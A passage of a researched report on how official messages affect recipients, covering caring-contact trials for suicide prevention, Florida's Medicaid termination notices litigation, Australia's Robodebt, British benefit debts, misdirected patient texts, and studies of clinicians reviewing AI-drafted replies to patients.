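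The comparison may not have been fair, because the pandemic started a few months before the programme did. The adjusted figures also show that card recipients were more likely to get outpatient mental health care (hazard ratio 1.19, interval 1.17 to 1.22), but in the raw figures they were less likely to get it (70.9%, against 75.1% of the others). Some adjustment was necessary because fewer of the recipients had been in care the year before. The finding that cards encouraged people to seek care depends on that adjustment being correct. If it is, clinicians may also have recorded more of the recipients' suicide attempts because they were in care more often, which would hide some of the cards' benefit.

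A later analysis of the veterans' programme also found no effect on deaths or suicide-related events but did find more use of outpatient care, according to MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have* (2025), a medical news report. A recent meta-analysis that Reger and colleagues cite found fewer suicide attempts one year after people joined a trial, but not after two years. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* (2026) describes the evidence on suicide deaths and hospital visits as mixed.

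Motto's patients may have benefited more because they had so little other contact. They had turned down treatment or dropped out of it, so a letter might have been the only sign that anyone at the hospital remembered them. Over 90% of the veterans saw a clinician as outpatients during the year, so a card probably mattered less to them.

### Whether anyone reads the replies

Caring contacts require nothing from the recipient, but many include a way to reach a person. The veterans' cards gave a phone number for questions and came with details of the crisis line. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* (2025) describes a trial of about 30 texts that young adults don't have to answer, though they can reply to ask for help. Ruth had no such option when she got the text about her kidney result.

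Most trials of caring texts let people reply, but health services mostly send one-way texts, which people can't answer. It is unknown whether one-way texts work as well, according to *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care*, an outline from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. A service that cites the trials to justify one-way texts may therefore be leaving out the part that helped, the ability to reply.

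SPRING, a trial in Idaho, randomly assigns about 850 people at risk of suicide to usual care, one-way texts, or texts they can answer, with trained staff replying. The researchers predicted that the one-way texts would do worse. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care*.

SPRING can show whether having a person read replies helps recipients, including those who never write back. They might be comforted just to know that a reply would reach somebody. If the two kinds of text do equally well, services could save the cost of staff, although they would still need a way to notice a reply from a person in danger.

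*Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Research*, from St. Luke's, describes an earlier trial by the same health system that compared texts or emails with phone calls among 1,520 patients. One group got at least one call from a suicide prevention hotline and could have more over about three months. The other group got one phone conversation and 25 messages over a year, and staff wrote individual answers to any replies. Radin, Shaw and colleagues write in *Comparative effectiveness of safety planning intervention with instrumental support calls* that nobody had compared the two methods before.

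Both groups in this trial could reach a person, so it tests whether talking or writing is better, not what a person adds to an automated message. A small pilot that began at a Chicago children's hospital in January 2026 is closer to that question. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, the pilot plans to assign 75 families to phone calls, automatic portal messages or usual care. Each family has a young person who came to the emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. With about 25 families in each group, the pilot will mainly show whether a larger trial is practical.

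### Asking how people felt

Like the reminder trials, most of these trials didn't measure distress. They counted enrolments, hospital visits, suicide attempts or deaths. The extra money from SNAP may ease someone's worries for months, even if she found the phone call humiliating.

It would have been useful to survey the people in the Pennsylvania records who called the department and then didn't apply. They made up nearly 200 of every 1,000 people who got only the letter, and about 120 of every 1,000 who also had a helper. Some had probably learned that they weren't eligible, but others may have given up on something they wanted, and the records can't show how many were upset.

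The experiment also tested a letter with good news. A notice that ends someone's benefits is more likely to cause distress, and its reader may need an answer more than help with a form. A person on the phone could make a bigger difference to distress in that case, particularly if the notice is wrong and the person can correct it, but we can't estimate the size of that difference from the rise in SNAP enrolment.

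Only 70 people in the veterans' programme opted out, fewer than one in a thousand, so the cards probably didn't anger many people. But opting out required a phone call, and a veteran who disliked the cards could more easily throw them away.

Automated messages may reduce distress even if nobody reads the replies. *Effectiveness of Text Messages and Text Messages Plus Peer Support* (2025) describes Text4Hope, a programme that sent daily supportive texts to more than 50,000 people during the pandemic. Evaluations found that the texts reduced distress and that people liked them. But these people had signed up for encouragement, so their responses are weak evidence of how people react to an unexpected bill or biopsy result. The 2025 trial tested one-way texts, with and without a peer supporter, on people leaving psychiatric care, and its main outcomes were readmission and length of stay.

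Researchers can measure feelings more directly. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* (2025) describes a planned trial of caring texts with 510 veterans and serving members of the military. Researchers will ask participants about loneliness, hopelessness and psychological pain, and will use repeated short questions in daily life to track suicidal urges and whether people feel they matter to others.

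A benefits agency could combine those questions with the Pennsylvania design. It could send everyone the same notice, give a random half the direct number of someone authorized to correct mistakes, and ask both halves how they felt that evening and a month later. It would also need to contact people who never called, since in Pennsylvania they were the sickest and the least likely to get help. A hospital could run a similar trial of pre-test counselling, for which the evidence so far comes from surveys.

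## Benefit letters and misdirected messages in courts, inquiries and incident reports

Courts and inquiries start with people who have already been harmed and work back to the message, whereas experimental trials send a message and measure what people do next. Judges can make an agency hand over its templates, and they can listen to recorded phone calls and hear lawyers question officials under oath. They therefore often learn how a letter caused harm in far more detail than a survey could provide. They learn much less about how often it happened, because they hear mainly from people who complained and found a lawyer.

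*Chianne D. v. Harris* is a lawsuit over the letters Florida sends when it ends someone's Medicaid. Four mothers testified at the trial in 2024. In *Appellants' Opening Brief*, the state's lawyers, Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026), point out that officials had rechecked more than four million people's eligibility. Judge Marcia Morales Howard had already considered this argument. According to *Case Explainer*, by the mothers' lawyers, Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), testimony about how officials make decisions had convinced her of a significant risk of error throughout the process.

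But knowing that the risk is significant doesn't establish how often errors occur, and Florida may not know either. Lynn Hearn, one of the mothers' lawyers, saw no sign during the case that the state regularly audits its decisions, according to Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026).

### How Florida ended people's Medicaid

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money to keep people on Medicaid even if their income rose. That arrangement ended on 31 March 2023, and Florida resumed checking who still qualified. By March 2024, the class (the group on whose behalf the mothers sued) had 497,918 members, according to the Florida Health Justice Project, which helped represent them. Officials had found their incomes too high and sent them notices that gave neither the income counted nor the limit. The figure doesn't measure how many people lost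 Medicaid by mistake. Many probably did earn too much, and some may have got their coverage back since.

*Response Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Grusin, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), the mothers' appeal brief, cites the judge's findings by page and explains how the state produced the notices. Staff enter a family's income into FLORIDA, a 35-year-old mainframe system that applies the eligibility rules automatically. Anyone over the income limit moves to a programme called Medically Needy, which pays for care only after the person has run up a set amount of medical bills that month. During this switch, the system deletes the calculation behind the decision to end Medicaid. It then builds a notice from template sections, and nobody reads it before it goes out.

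One notice could contain several sections headed "Medicaid", some approving coverage, some denying it and one ending it. The sections often concerned different categories of coverage, such as those for children or for women who had recently given birth, but the heading rarely showed which. The system also listed people's names in sections that had nothing to do with them, and officials didn't know how it chose the groupings.

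The reason for the decision came from a list of standard codes. Only one was specific to income ("Your household income is too high to qualify for this program"), and some people who had lost coverage because of their income instead received the message "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program." The income code also came with the wrong legal citation, to a rule about cash assistance.

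The notices also left out the four facts a person would need to check the decision: the income officials had counted, the household size, the coverage category, and the income limit for that category.

The state describes the same notices more favourably. Bardos and colleagues stress that each had only one section ending Medicaid, with a bold, underlined heading and a first sentence giving the date coverage would stop. The section on Medically Needy also explained that the person's income was over the Medicaid limit. A reader who knew which parts mattered could therefore have worked out the decision. But the notices confused the state's own witnesses at trial, as well as the judge, who had lawyers to help her and far more time than a parent who received one in the post.

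### What happened to the four mothers

Lily Mezquita was seven months pregnant when Florida ended her Medicaid in July 2023. One notice gave help from another programme as the reason, but she did not know which programme it meant. A second mentioned income only in a section denying her coverage for two earlier months, when she had in fact been covered. She testified that she was "confused, scared, and desperate". She called the state seven times in one day, and two of the calls lasted over two hours. While she had no coverage, she went into early labour and paid for medicines herself. The notices may have had nothing to do with the early labour, but they made it harder for her to get her coverage back in time.

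Her ten-year-old son had lost his coverage two months earlier. When she questioned the decision at a state office, staff confirmed it without explaining why, so she accepted it. Officials later looked at pay stubs they had ignored and found that he had qualified all along. Mistakes like this may never appear in complaint counts, because the people who could complain believe the agency.

The notice Jennifer V. got about her two-year-old had seven Medically Needy sections and one Medicaid section. She thought the state was changing the amount the family had to pay before Medically Needy would help. When she realised her child was losing Medicaid, she thought the state was moving the child to another insurance programme. Officials had used the wrong household size and old data that added $1,730 to the family's earnings. The child went without coverage for months, and Jennifer V. paid for care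 with a credit card and skipped a screening and a vaccination because of the cost.

Kimber Taylor and her newborn son lost coverage within weeks of his birth, although both were entitled to 12 months of it regardless of the family's income. She did not appeal because she feared having to repay benefits if she lost. Notices at the time warned that people who lost an appeal would have to repay benefits, which was not the state's policy. Florida corrected the notices in April 2024, but Grusin and colleagues report that the old warning still appeared in several other places, including the letter confirming a hearing request.

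Chianne D., whose daughter has cystic fibrosis, learned only a few days beforehand that the family's Medicaid was ending. She called six times and got conflicting answers. One agent wrongly told her that her baby son was losing coverage too. She asked for a hearing, then dropped the request once her daughter had other insurance. She didn't learn that she herself still qualified until after she had a lawyer.

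The judge counted confusion, stress, anxiety, lost time and the inability to plan for losing insurance as irreparable harm. This is a legal finding about the class and the witnesses, and nobody measured the women's anxiety with a questionnaire. But it rests on hours of recorded calls and on testimony the state could challenge, so it depends less on memory than most interview studies do.

### Why a call centre didn't cure the notices

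Florida argued that anyone who didn't understand a notice could ask. In April 2024, callers asked to speak to an agent 1.38 million times, and agents answered 444,319 of those calls, or 32%. According to Avery and colleagues, the phone system cut off 54% of the calls instead of putting them on hold. Most of the rest presumably gave up while waiting. Those who got through waited 20 minutes on average, and longer if their question was about income, because only senior agents could answer it.

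Bardos and colleagues argue that the judge misread these figures and made the call centre look less accessible than it was. They may be right, because the figures count calls rather than callers. Someone who is cut off six times and gets through on the seventh try does reach an agent, even though only 14% of her calls succeed, so the share of people who eventually got an answer was probably higher than 32%. That share could still have excluded many of the people with the least time to redial, such as Mezquita, who had to ask for time off work to wait on hold.

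Reaching an agent often didn't help much. The system had deleted the original calculation, so the agent had to reconstruct it under time pressure. In recorded calls, agents and supervisors gave wrong income limits and failed to recognise that a woman with a baby qualified for postpartum coverage. The judge called what Mezquita heard "astounding in its inaccuracies".

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the experience of Jarvis Ramil, who helps families with Medicaid. The state notes that he had phoned the call centre more than 1,000 times and said he got correct information about income on all but a handful of calls. The mothers' lawyers note that he had learned to ask for the "income budget", and that he advised his clients not to call because they could come away more confused. Both accounts can be true. The call centre worked for someone who knew the agency's vocabulary, but that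 is weak evidence that it worked for a frightened parent.

Judge Howard's ruling of 6 January (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) gives two reasons why the call centre couldn't make up for the flaws in the notices. First, the state must provide an adequate explanation itself rather than leave people to obtain one. Second, the call centre and other sources didn't provide the information reliably or in time. Florida could fix the second problem by hiring and training more staff, but the first would remain even if an expert answered every call immediately.

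The legal test comes from two Supreme Court cases on due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. *Mullane* (1950) requires notice that is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to tell people what is happening and let them object. *Goldberg* (1970) concerned notices ending welfare payments. Judge Howard read the two cases together as requiring a notice to give people enough information to assess whether the decision is accurate and whether to challenge it.

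Florida's best counterargument was *Arrington v. Helms*, a 2006 decision by the same appeal court that would hear its case. Alabama sent parents on welfare a monthly notice showing how much child support it had collected, kept and paid out, but not how it had calculated their share. The court found this adequate, partly because parents could call a hotline or visit an office. Bardos and colleagues add that Alabama's hotline was also bad, with many unanswered calls and obsolete equipment. Judge Howard thought Florida's case was different because Alabama's notices gave figures specific to each parent, and because Alabama wasn't ending a benefit that people needed to live. The first distinction seems more convincing, because a parent who sees that the state collected $300 and paid her $50 at least knows what to ask about.

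The state also cited the cost. The Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026) reported that its lawyers told the court that adding personal details would be an "extra-large project". Judge Howard rejected the idea that a state may keep violating people's rights because complying costs too much.

### What a notice must now contain

Under the ruling, a notice must state clearly that Medicaid is ending, for whom and why. When the reason is income, the notice must also give the household size, the income counted, the category of coverage, any change of category, and the income limit. The table compares an unclear notice with one that meets these requirements, using an invented family and invented figures. Rosa lives with her partner, their five-year-old daughter Mia and a new baby.

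| | Unclear notice | Notice with the required facts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Two sections headed "Medicaid", one denying coverage and one ending it | Medicaid will end on 31 July |
| Person affected | Rosa, Mia and the baby, all listed together | Mia only |
| Reason | Same type of help from another programme | Income above the limit |
| Category of coverage | Missing | Child, with no change |
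| Household size | Missing | 3 |
| Income counted | Missing | $3,200 a month |
| Income limit | Missing | $2,900 a month |

With the first notice, Rosa can't tell whether all three of them are losing coverage, and the reason it gives leads her to look for a programme that doesn't exist. The second notice shows the household size, so she sees at once that officials have left somebody out. If the limit for four people is $3,500, Mia still qualifies. Rosa can spot the mistake without knowing that limit, and she can now call and ask why the state thinks three people live in her home.

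The second notice could still upset her, perhaps sooner than the first, because she would understand immediately that her daughter was about to lose her insurance. But she would know who was affected and could challenge the decision before 31 July.

Even with the better notice, people would miss some errors. Taylor might have noticed that officials had counted income she wasn't earning while on unpaid leave. But to spot the more basic error, she would have needed to know that her income didn't matter in the year after giving birth. She couldn't have learned that from the four facts, although the name of her category would have given her something to look up.

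### A million corrected notices

A court order required Florida to stop ending coverage over income until it fixed its notices, and Florida told the court that it had done so from 23 February 2026. The order also required Florida to write again to people it had already cut off. In April, the appeal court refused to suspend the order. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), Florida then had until 1 May to send corrected notices to people without coverage or reinstate them.

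The state met the deadline by sending roughly one million notices, though to far fewer people, because it often sends duplicates to the same household. Hearn asked why, if Florida could produce these letters in months, it couldn't use the same technology to fix its ordinary notices. The question is fair, but writing once to a known list is easier than changing a system that must produce a correct notice for every new decision. When the Florida Trib reported on the letters, before the appeal hearing in August, the state had still not finished the permanent repair.

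The corrected notices still confused some people. Amy LeBlanc's 11-year-old daughter, who has cerebral palsy, asthma and sleep apnoea, lost her Medicaid in 2024. The first letter didn't mention income, and LeBlanc assumed she had done something wrong. The corrected one gave the household size, the category and an income of $3,727.75 a month, but not how officials had calculated that income. LeBlanc later found that they had left out deductions for her husband's gig work driving for Amazon and DoorDash. She hadn't known she was supposed to report them, and her calls with an agent left her stressed and confused. While she waited for a hearing, she was paying $256 a month for a private plan and had stopped her daughter's physical and occupational therapy.

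Her notice met the court's requirements, but those requirements didn't cover what confused her. The state says the order now requires it to show its calculations, while the mothers' lawyers say it has to show only the result. The result is probably enough for someone with a salary and one employer, because she can compare it with her payslip. People with irregular earnings need to see the deductions too, and they're more likely to be near the income limit for part of the year.

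The second mailing could also help to show how many mistakes the first notices had hidden, which the trial couldn't. Hundreds of thousands of people got an unclear notice and later a clearer one about the same decision. If Florida counted how many then asked for a hearing and won, it would have a minimum figure for those mistakes, since some people had moved, found other insurance or stopped opening the state's letters. In mid-2026 it was still unclear how many had asked for hearings or regained coverage.

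Sexton (2026) reported in *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters* that Judge Adalberto Jordan told the state's lawyer at the August appeal hearing, "This is pretty bad." On 4 November 2026, the court upheld Judge Howard's ruling. According to Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, the decision keeps her order in force, so before Florida ends people's Medicaid over income, it must give them the figures it used.

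### A wrong decision and a bad letter

Officials made wrong decisions about the Florida families' coverage and sent notices that hid the mistakes. With clear notices, some families would still have had a frightening week, but more of them could have corrected the error before their coverage ended. Much of the harm from a bad letter therefore comes from prolonging a wrong decision. Even if the decisions had been correct, the same notices would have left families confused, on hold for hours and with little time to arrange other insurance.

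A letter can also be so unclear that it doesn't upset the person who reads it. On 2 January 2026, Maria Joseph, a hospice nurse who was pregnant with her fourth child, received an eight-page notice. The only sign that her own coverage was ending was the line "Maria Joseph Ineligible", with no explanation of what she was ineligible for. She found out from her midwife, and missed an ultrasound while she waited for the state to restore her Medicaid. If a researcher had asked her that evening whether the letter had made her anxious, she might have reported no distress.

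Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much of the harm can come from the decision itself. From 2015, Centrelink, the government's benefits service, compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details of when someone had earned the money, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, so the system would calculate an overpayment even if he had reported his earnings correctly.

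BehaviourWorks Australia's *Dear Centrelink*, a commentary by a research group at Monash University, reproduces parts of the letter that people received in an early version of the scheme. The letter was headed "Important information about your employment income" and asked people to check the enclosed figures and confirm their income online by a certain date. If they didn't, Centrelink would "update" their details using those figures. The letter mentioned a possible debt only near the end, and the quoted passages don't mention averaging. Someone could easily have taken the letter for routine record-keeping and ignored it, or confirmed an accurate annual total without realising what Centrelink would do with it.

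Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters also left out the number of the helpline set up for these cases. The omission fitted the scheme's aim of saving staff time by moving people online. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier, and those without records or a computer had the most trouble.

BehaviourWorks Australia proposes a version of the letter that opens by telling people they may have been overpaid, explains that it is not a debt notice, assumes they deal honestly with Centrelink, and gives an email address and phone number. The group had used a similar approach in letters asking drivers in the state of Victoria for a medical report. The share who replied on time rose from 49% to 62%, though this doesn't show how the letters made drivers feel.

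In Robodebt, a friendlier letter with a phone number would have helped people who knew that the figures were misleading, but it could also have persuaded others to cooperate with a wrong calculation. The commentary recognises that good wording can't fix a letter sent in error, and the government itself estimated that 20% of the letters were. Disclosing the averaging would have been more useful than a warm tone, because the man in the example could have seen that he was assumed to have earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when he had no job.

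A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Such testimony can show that a debt weighed heavily on someone in their last weeks, but not how much of their distress came from the letter rather than the debt itself, calls from collectors or troubles they already had. It is strong evidence that an agency should check that people it knows little about owe money before sending them demands, but it can't be used to estimate how often such letters lead to a death.

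### Benefit debts in Britain

Many benefit debts in Britain are real, at least in the sense that the government did pay too much. *Nothing personal* (Smith and Murray, 2025), a report for the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, says that 1.1 million people owe the Department for Work and Pensions for overpaid benefits. Some overpayments result from the department's own mistakes and others from changes in people's lives.

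The department can start taking 15% of a person's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, within a month of finding the debt. This can come to £60 a month, and the person has little chance to explain their circumstances first. Dan Weir of the same charity argues in *Faceless and impersonal* (2025) that a bank, by contrast, usually spends weeks or months contacting a customer and can't take the money directly without a court order.

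One claimant told the charity that the demand had caused "severe anxiety for months", because they had already spent the money and the mistake wasn't theirs. Another said that officials had accused them of inventing their mental health problems. The charity gathered these accounts from its own panel of people with experience of mental health problems, so they show how the process can affect people who are already unwell, but not how the average debtor reacts.

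They also say more about the deduction than about the letter. Someone who has to live on £60 less a month will struggle however kindly the department words the letter. The charity's main recommendation is therefore that officials find out what a person can afford before they take anything, which would also give the person a reason to talk to someone before losing the money.

Reaching a person helped some claimants. One said that once they reached the right department by phone, staff were nearly always very helpful, and sometimes kind and willing to go at a pace the claimant could manage. Weir presents such cases as good practice that should be standard. In Florida, the staff who answered often couldn't explain the decision because the system had deleted the calculation. A sympathetic official can ease a caller's distress, but needs access to the facts and the authority to change the decision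 to resolve its cause.

### Messages that reached the wrong people

In all these cases, the letter came with a real loss or the threat of one, so it is hard to say how much distress the letter itself added. A misdirected message has no such loss or threat behind it, so everything the reader feels comes from the message itself.

On 23 December 2022, a doctors' surgery near Doncaster, in northern England, texted patients that they had aggressive lung cancer that had spread. The text also mentioned a form used to claim benefits for terminally ill people. About an hour later, the surgery texted again to apologise and explain that it had meant to wish them a merry Christmas. One woman who was waiting for test results told the BBC she broke down when she read the first message.

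Her reaction shows why the same mistake can hurt some people much more than others. A healthy 25-year-old might have guessed that the text was an error, but she was already waiting for a result, and this was the news she feared. To protect her, the surgery needed a check on who would receive the text rather than gentler wording, and perhaps also a rule against sending any cancer diagnosis in a bulk message.

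In October 2025, MaineHealth, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, sent 531 living patients letters that treated them as dead and discussed how to settle their estates. It blamed a computer system that produces letters to the families of people who have died, and said that the patients' medical records didn't list them as dead. That matters for their care, but a patient reading the letter at home couldn't have known it, and might reasonably have worried that the hospital would cancel her appointments or that her insurer would stop paying.

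Both senders knew who had received the message and could send them all the same correction. The Florida notices were harder to correct because each combined its sections differently, and nobody knew which ones contained a mistake until a family found it.

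## AI drafts that staff check before sending

Nobody read Florida's Medicaid notices before they went out, and a second check would probably have stopped the Doncaster text. Hospitals that use large language models to answer patients usually have a clinician check each draft. How well this protects patients depends on how carefully busy staff read the drafts, which researchers have only begun to measure.

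### From a patient's message to a reply

Suppose Ruth sends a message through the patient portal asking whether a filtration rate of 41 is dangerous. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large Dutch teaching hospital would handle it. One language model sorts her message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then writes a draft using the standing instruction for that category, her message and selected details from her record, such as her age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. If those details don't include last year's filtration rate, the draft can't include the fact that hers has barely changed.

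The draft waits in the inbox until Monday at eight, when a nurse opens Ruth's message and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. Ruth has heard nothing since Friday. The Dutch system had no button for sending a draft straight to the patient, so the nurse has to open a draft before sending it. She can edit it, delete it, or phone Ruth.

Drafted comments on test results follow the same steps but start with a result instead of a question. The model receives the result and parts of the record, then drafts a short explanation for the clinician to edit and send. At a hospital that releases results immediately, the patient may have read the result long before the explanation arrives.

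### How often staff use the drafts

One of the earliest pilots used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft replies to patients at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot's 162 clinicians used the drafts for 20% of replies on average. They spent no less time reading messages or writing replies, but those who answered surveys before and after the pilot felt less burdened and exhausted. The software produced no drafts for messages in languages other than English or sent on a patient's behalf, so the pilot is a poor guide to how drafts work for many of the people who most need a clear answer.

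A larger study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), followed 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the number of messages at more than 55,000. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, versus 355 for those written from scratch.

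The 24-second saving may not come from the drafts, because staff chose which ones to use and probably used them more often for easy questions. The system also produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, and staff lost time looking at text they didn't need. Some of the messages that got no reply were presumably thanks or questions that someone settled by phone, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how many patients were still waiting for an answer.

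The Dutch study, which also used GPT-4, covered 919 replies by 100 clinicians between March and June 2024. Clinicians started from the draft for 58% of replies, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of the text, so they made real use of a draft in only about a quarter of all replies. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies from a blank page, a difference that could easily be chance.

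Within that total, clinicians divided their time differently. Those who made real use of a draft spent 74 seconds writing instead of 88, but 53 seconds instead of 34 before they started. They presumably spent some of the extra 19 seconds reading the draft, and 19 seconds isn't long to check a paragraph of medical advice against a patient's record.

Use also varied between departments. Neurologists started from the draft for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%, though the oncologists sent only 70 replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that one set of instructions for every specialty suited some kinds of question better than others. They also conclude that the results imply safe use, which goes beyond their data. They measured time and word overlap but didn't assess whether the messages patients received were correct.

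One published exchange shows what a clinician can add. A patient recovering from a stomach virus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician's reply began with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow if the value was high. The draft answered the question, but the clinician's reply would probably have helped a worried patient more.

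Other pilots have had similarly modest results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, linked access to drafts with longer reading times and longer replies but found no change in the time spent replying. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review, describes a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per reply (23 for support staff and 3 for clinicians).

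### Drafted explanations of test results

Stanford later built a tool for the situation Ruth was in before she wrote to anyone, when she had a test result but no explanation. From January to March 2025, primary care clinicians there could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 244 clinicians who had used the tool at least once, and 93 replied.

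About 85% of the clinicians who answered the survey found the tool easy to use, 72% found it useful for laboratory results, and 72% thought it improved the quality of their explanations. They estimated that it saved a median of 1.1 minutes per result, although individual estimates ranged from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost. Just over half thought it was ready for wide use. The 151 clinicians who didn't reply may have liked it less, since someone who tries a tool once and gives up has little reason to fill in a survey about it.

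The written comments were less favourable about the content. Of 16 remarks about accuracy, 13 were negative, as were 6 of the 11 about completeness. One clinician wrote that some laboratory results were "not addressed or incorrectly addressed". If a patient has three values marked in red and the draft explains only two, she may assume that nobody wants to discuss the third.

About 42% of the respondents said the tool made them want to send comments more often. More frequent comments could help patients more than the wording does, if patients mainly want to know whether their own doctor has looked at the result. But a doctor who approves a fluent draft without opening the result gives the patient false reassurance, and the patient has no way of noticing.

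Another clinician used the tool less because patients wrote back with more questions. As with the portal records, those questions could have come from confused patients or from patients who now understood enough to ask.

### What a measure of editing captures

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to measure directly how much work a draft leaves staff, which can't be learned from counting how often they click on one. They used about 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at a rural American hospital system, training models on 144,000 and drawing their test messages from the rest. According to Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the portal already uses AI to draft replies. Seegmiller and colleagues write that the hospital network's caution about such tools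 kept them from using their models on live messages, so the study can't show how patients react to the drafts.

Their method compares a draft with the reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply. The researchers combine the two into a score called edit-F1:

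edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a doctor would write five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match hers, recall is 0.40, precision is 0.20 and edit-F1 is about 0.27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models tested, had similar scores, with a recall of 0.43, a precision of 0.20 and an edit-F1 of 0.26. The test used 100 partly synthetic messages, and the model was given instructions about what a good reply should cover.

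Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits. In the example, the doctor would delete eight sentences and add three, which makes 11 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing her own reply would take 15, so editing saves her about 27% of the changes. But if she ignores the draft and opens a blank reply, she has only five sentences to write. The percentage therefore compares editing the draft with deleting every sentence and writing a new reply, and does not estimate time saved. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but the researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes.

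A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. When the researchers scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Competent clinicians often answer the same message differently, and the best models' drafts came about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's reply did.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Smaller models with minimal instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and offered an assessment in 89%. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone who read only the draft might well have found it reassuring and complete.

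Edit-F1 also gives trivial and dangerous mistakes the same weight, so deleting a pleasantry counts as much as deleting a wrong dose. The score relies on the clinician making every change she should, and this assumption most needs testing.

### Drafts that seem to need no editing

A comparison from the Mayo Clinic gives a much more favourable picture of some of the same technology. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated three drafts for each of 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. One draft came from the tool built into Epic's record software. The other two came from systems that the hospital ran itself, one using GPT-4.1 and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians could see the patient's record but not which system had produced each draft.

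Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 drafts and 4.39 for the Gemini drafts. The clinicians thought about 70% of the drafts from the hospital's own systems needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. The hospital's systems could search its records and a specialist radiotherapy database, while Epic's worked from selected details. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better information.

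Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its drafts seemed to need heavy editing in one and hardly any in the other. The studies used different messages and set-ups, and they also measured different things. Seegmiller and colleagues measured how far a draft was from what a clinician would have written. Cao and colleagues asked clinicians whether a draft was acceptable, and a doctor can easily accept a reply that she would never have written herself.

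Drafts are helpful when they are correct, but the six clinicians in Cao and colleagues' study agreed much less about whether drafts were correct than about whether they were empathetic. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy. Part of the difference may be statistical, because agreement can score low on this scale when nearly all the ratings are high. Still, a clinician working alone will probably pass some drafts that a colleague would have corrected. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they say their results don't establish clinical safety.

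### Errors that reviewers miss

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 study of drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that this approach assumes experts will catch every critical error.

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians remove errors from AI drafts before sending them. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors.

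On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each one was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. When surveyed, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

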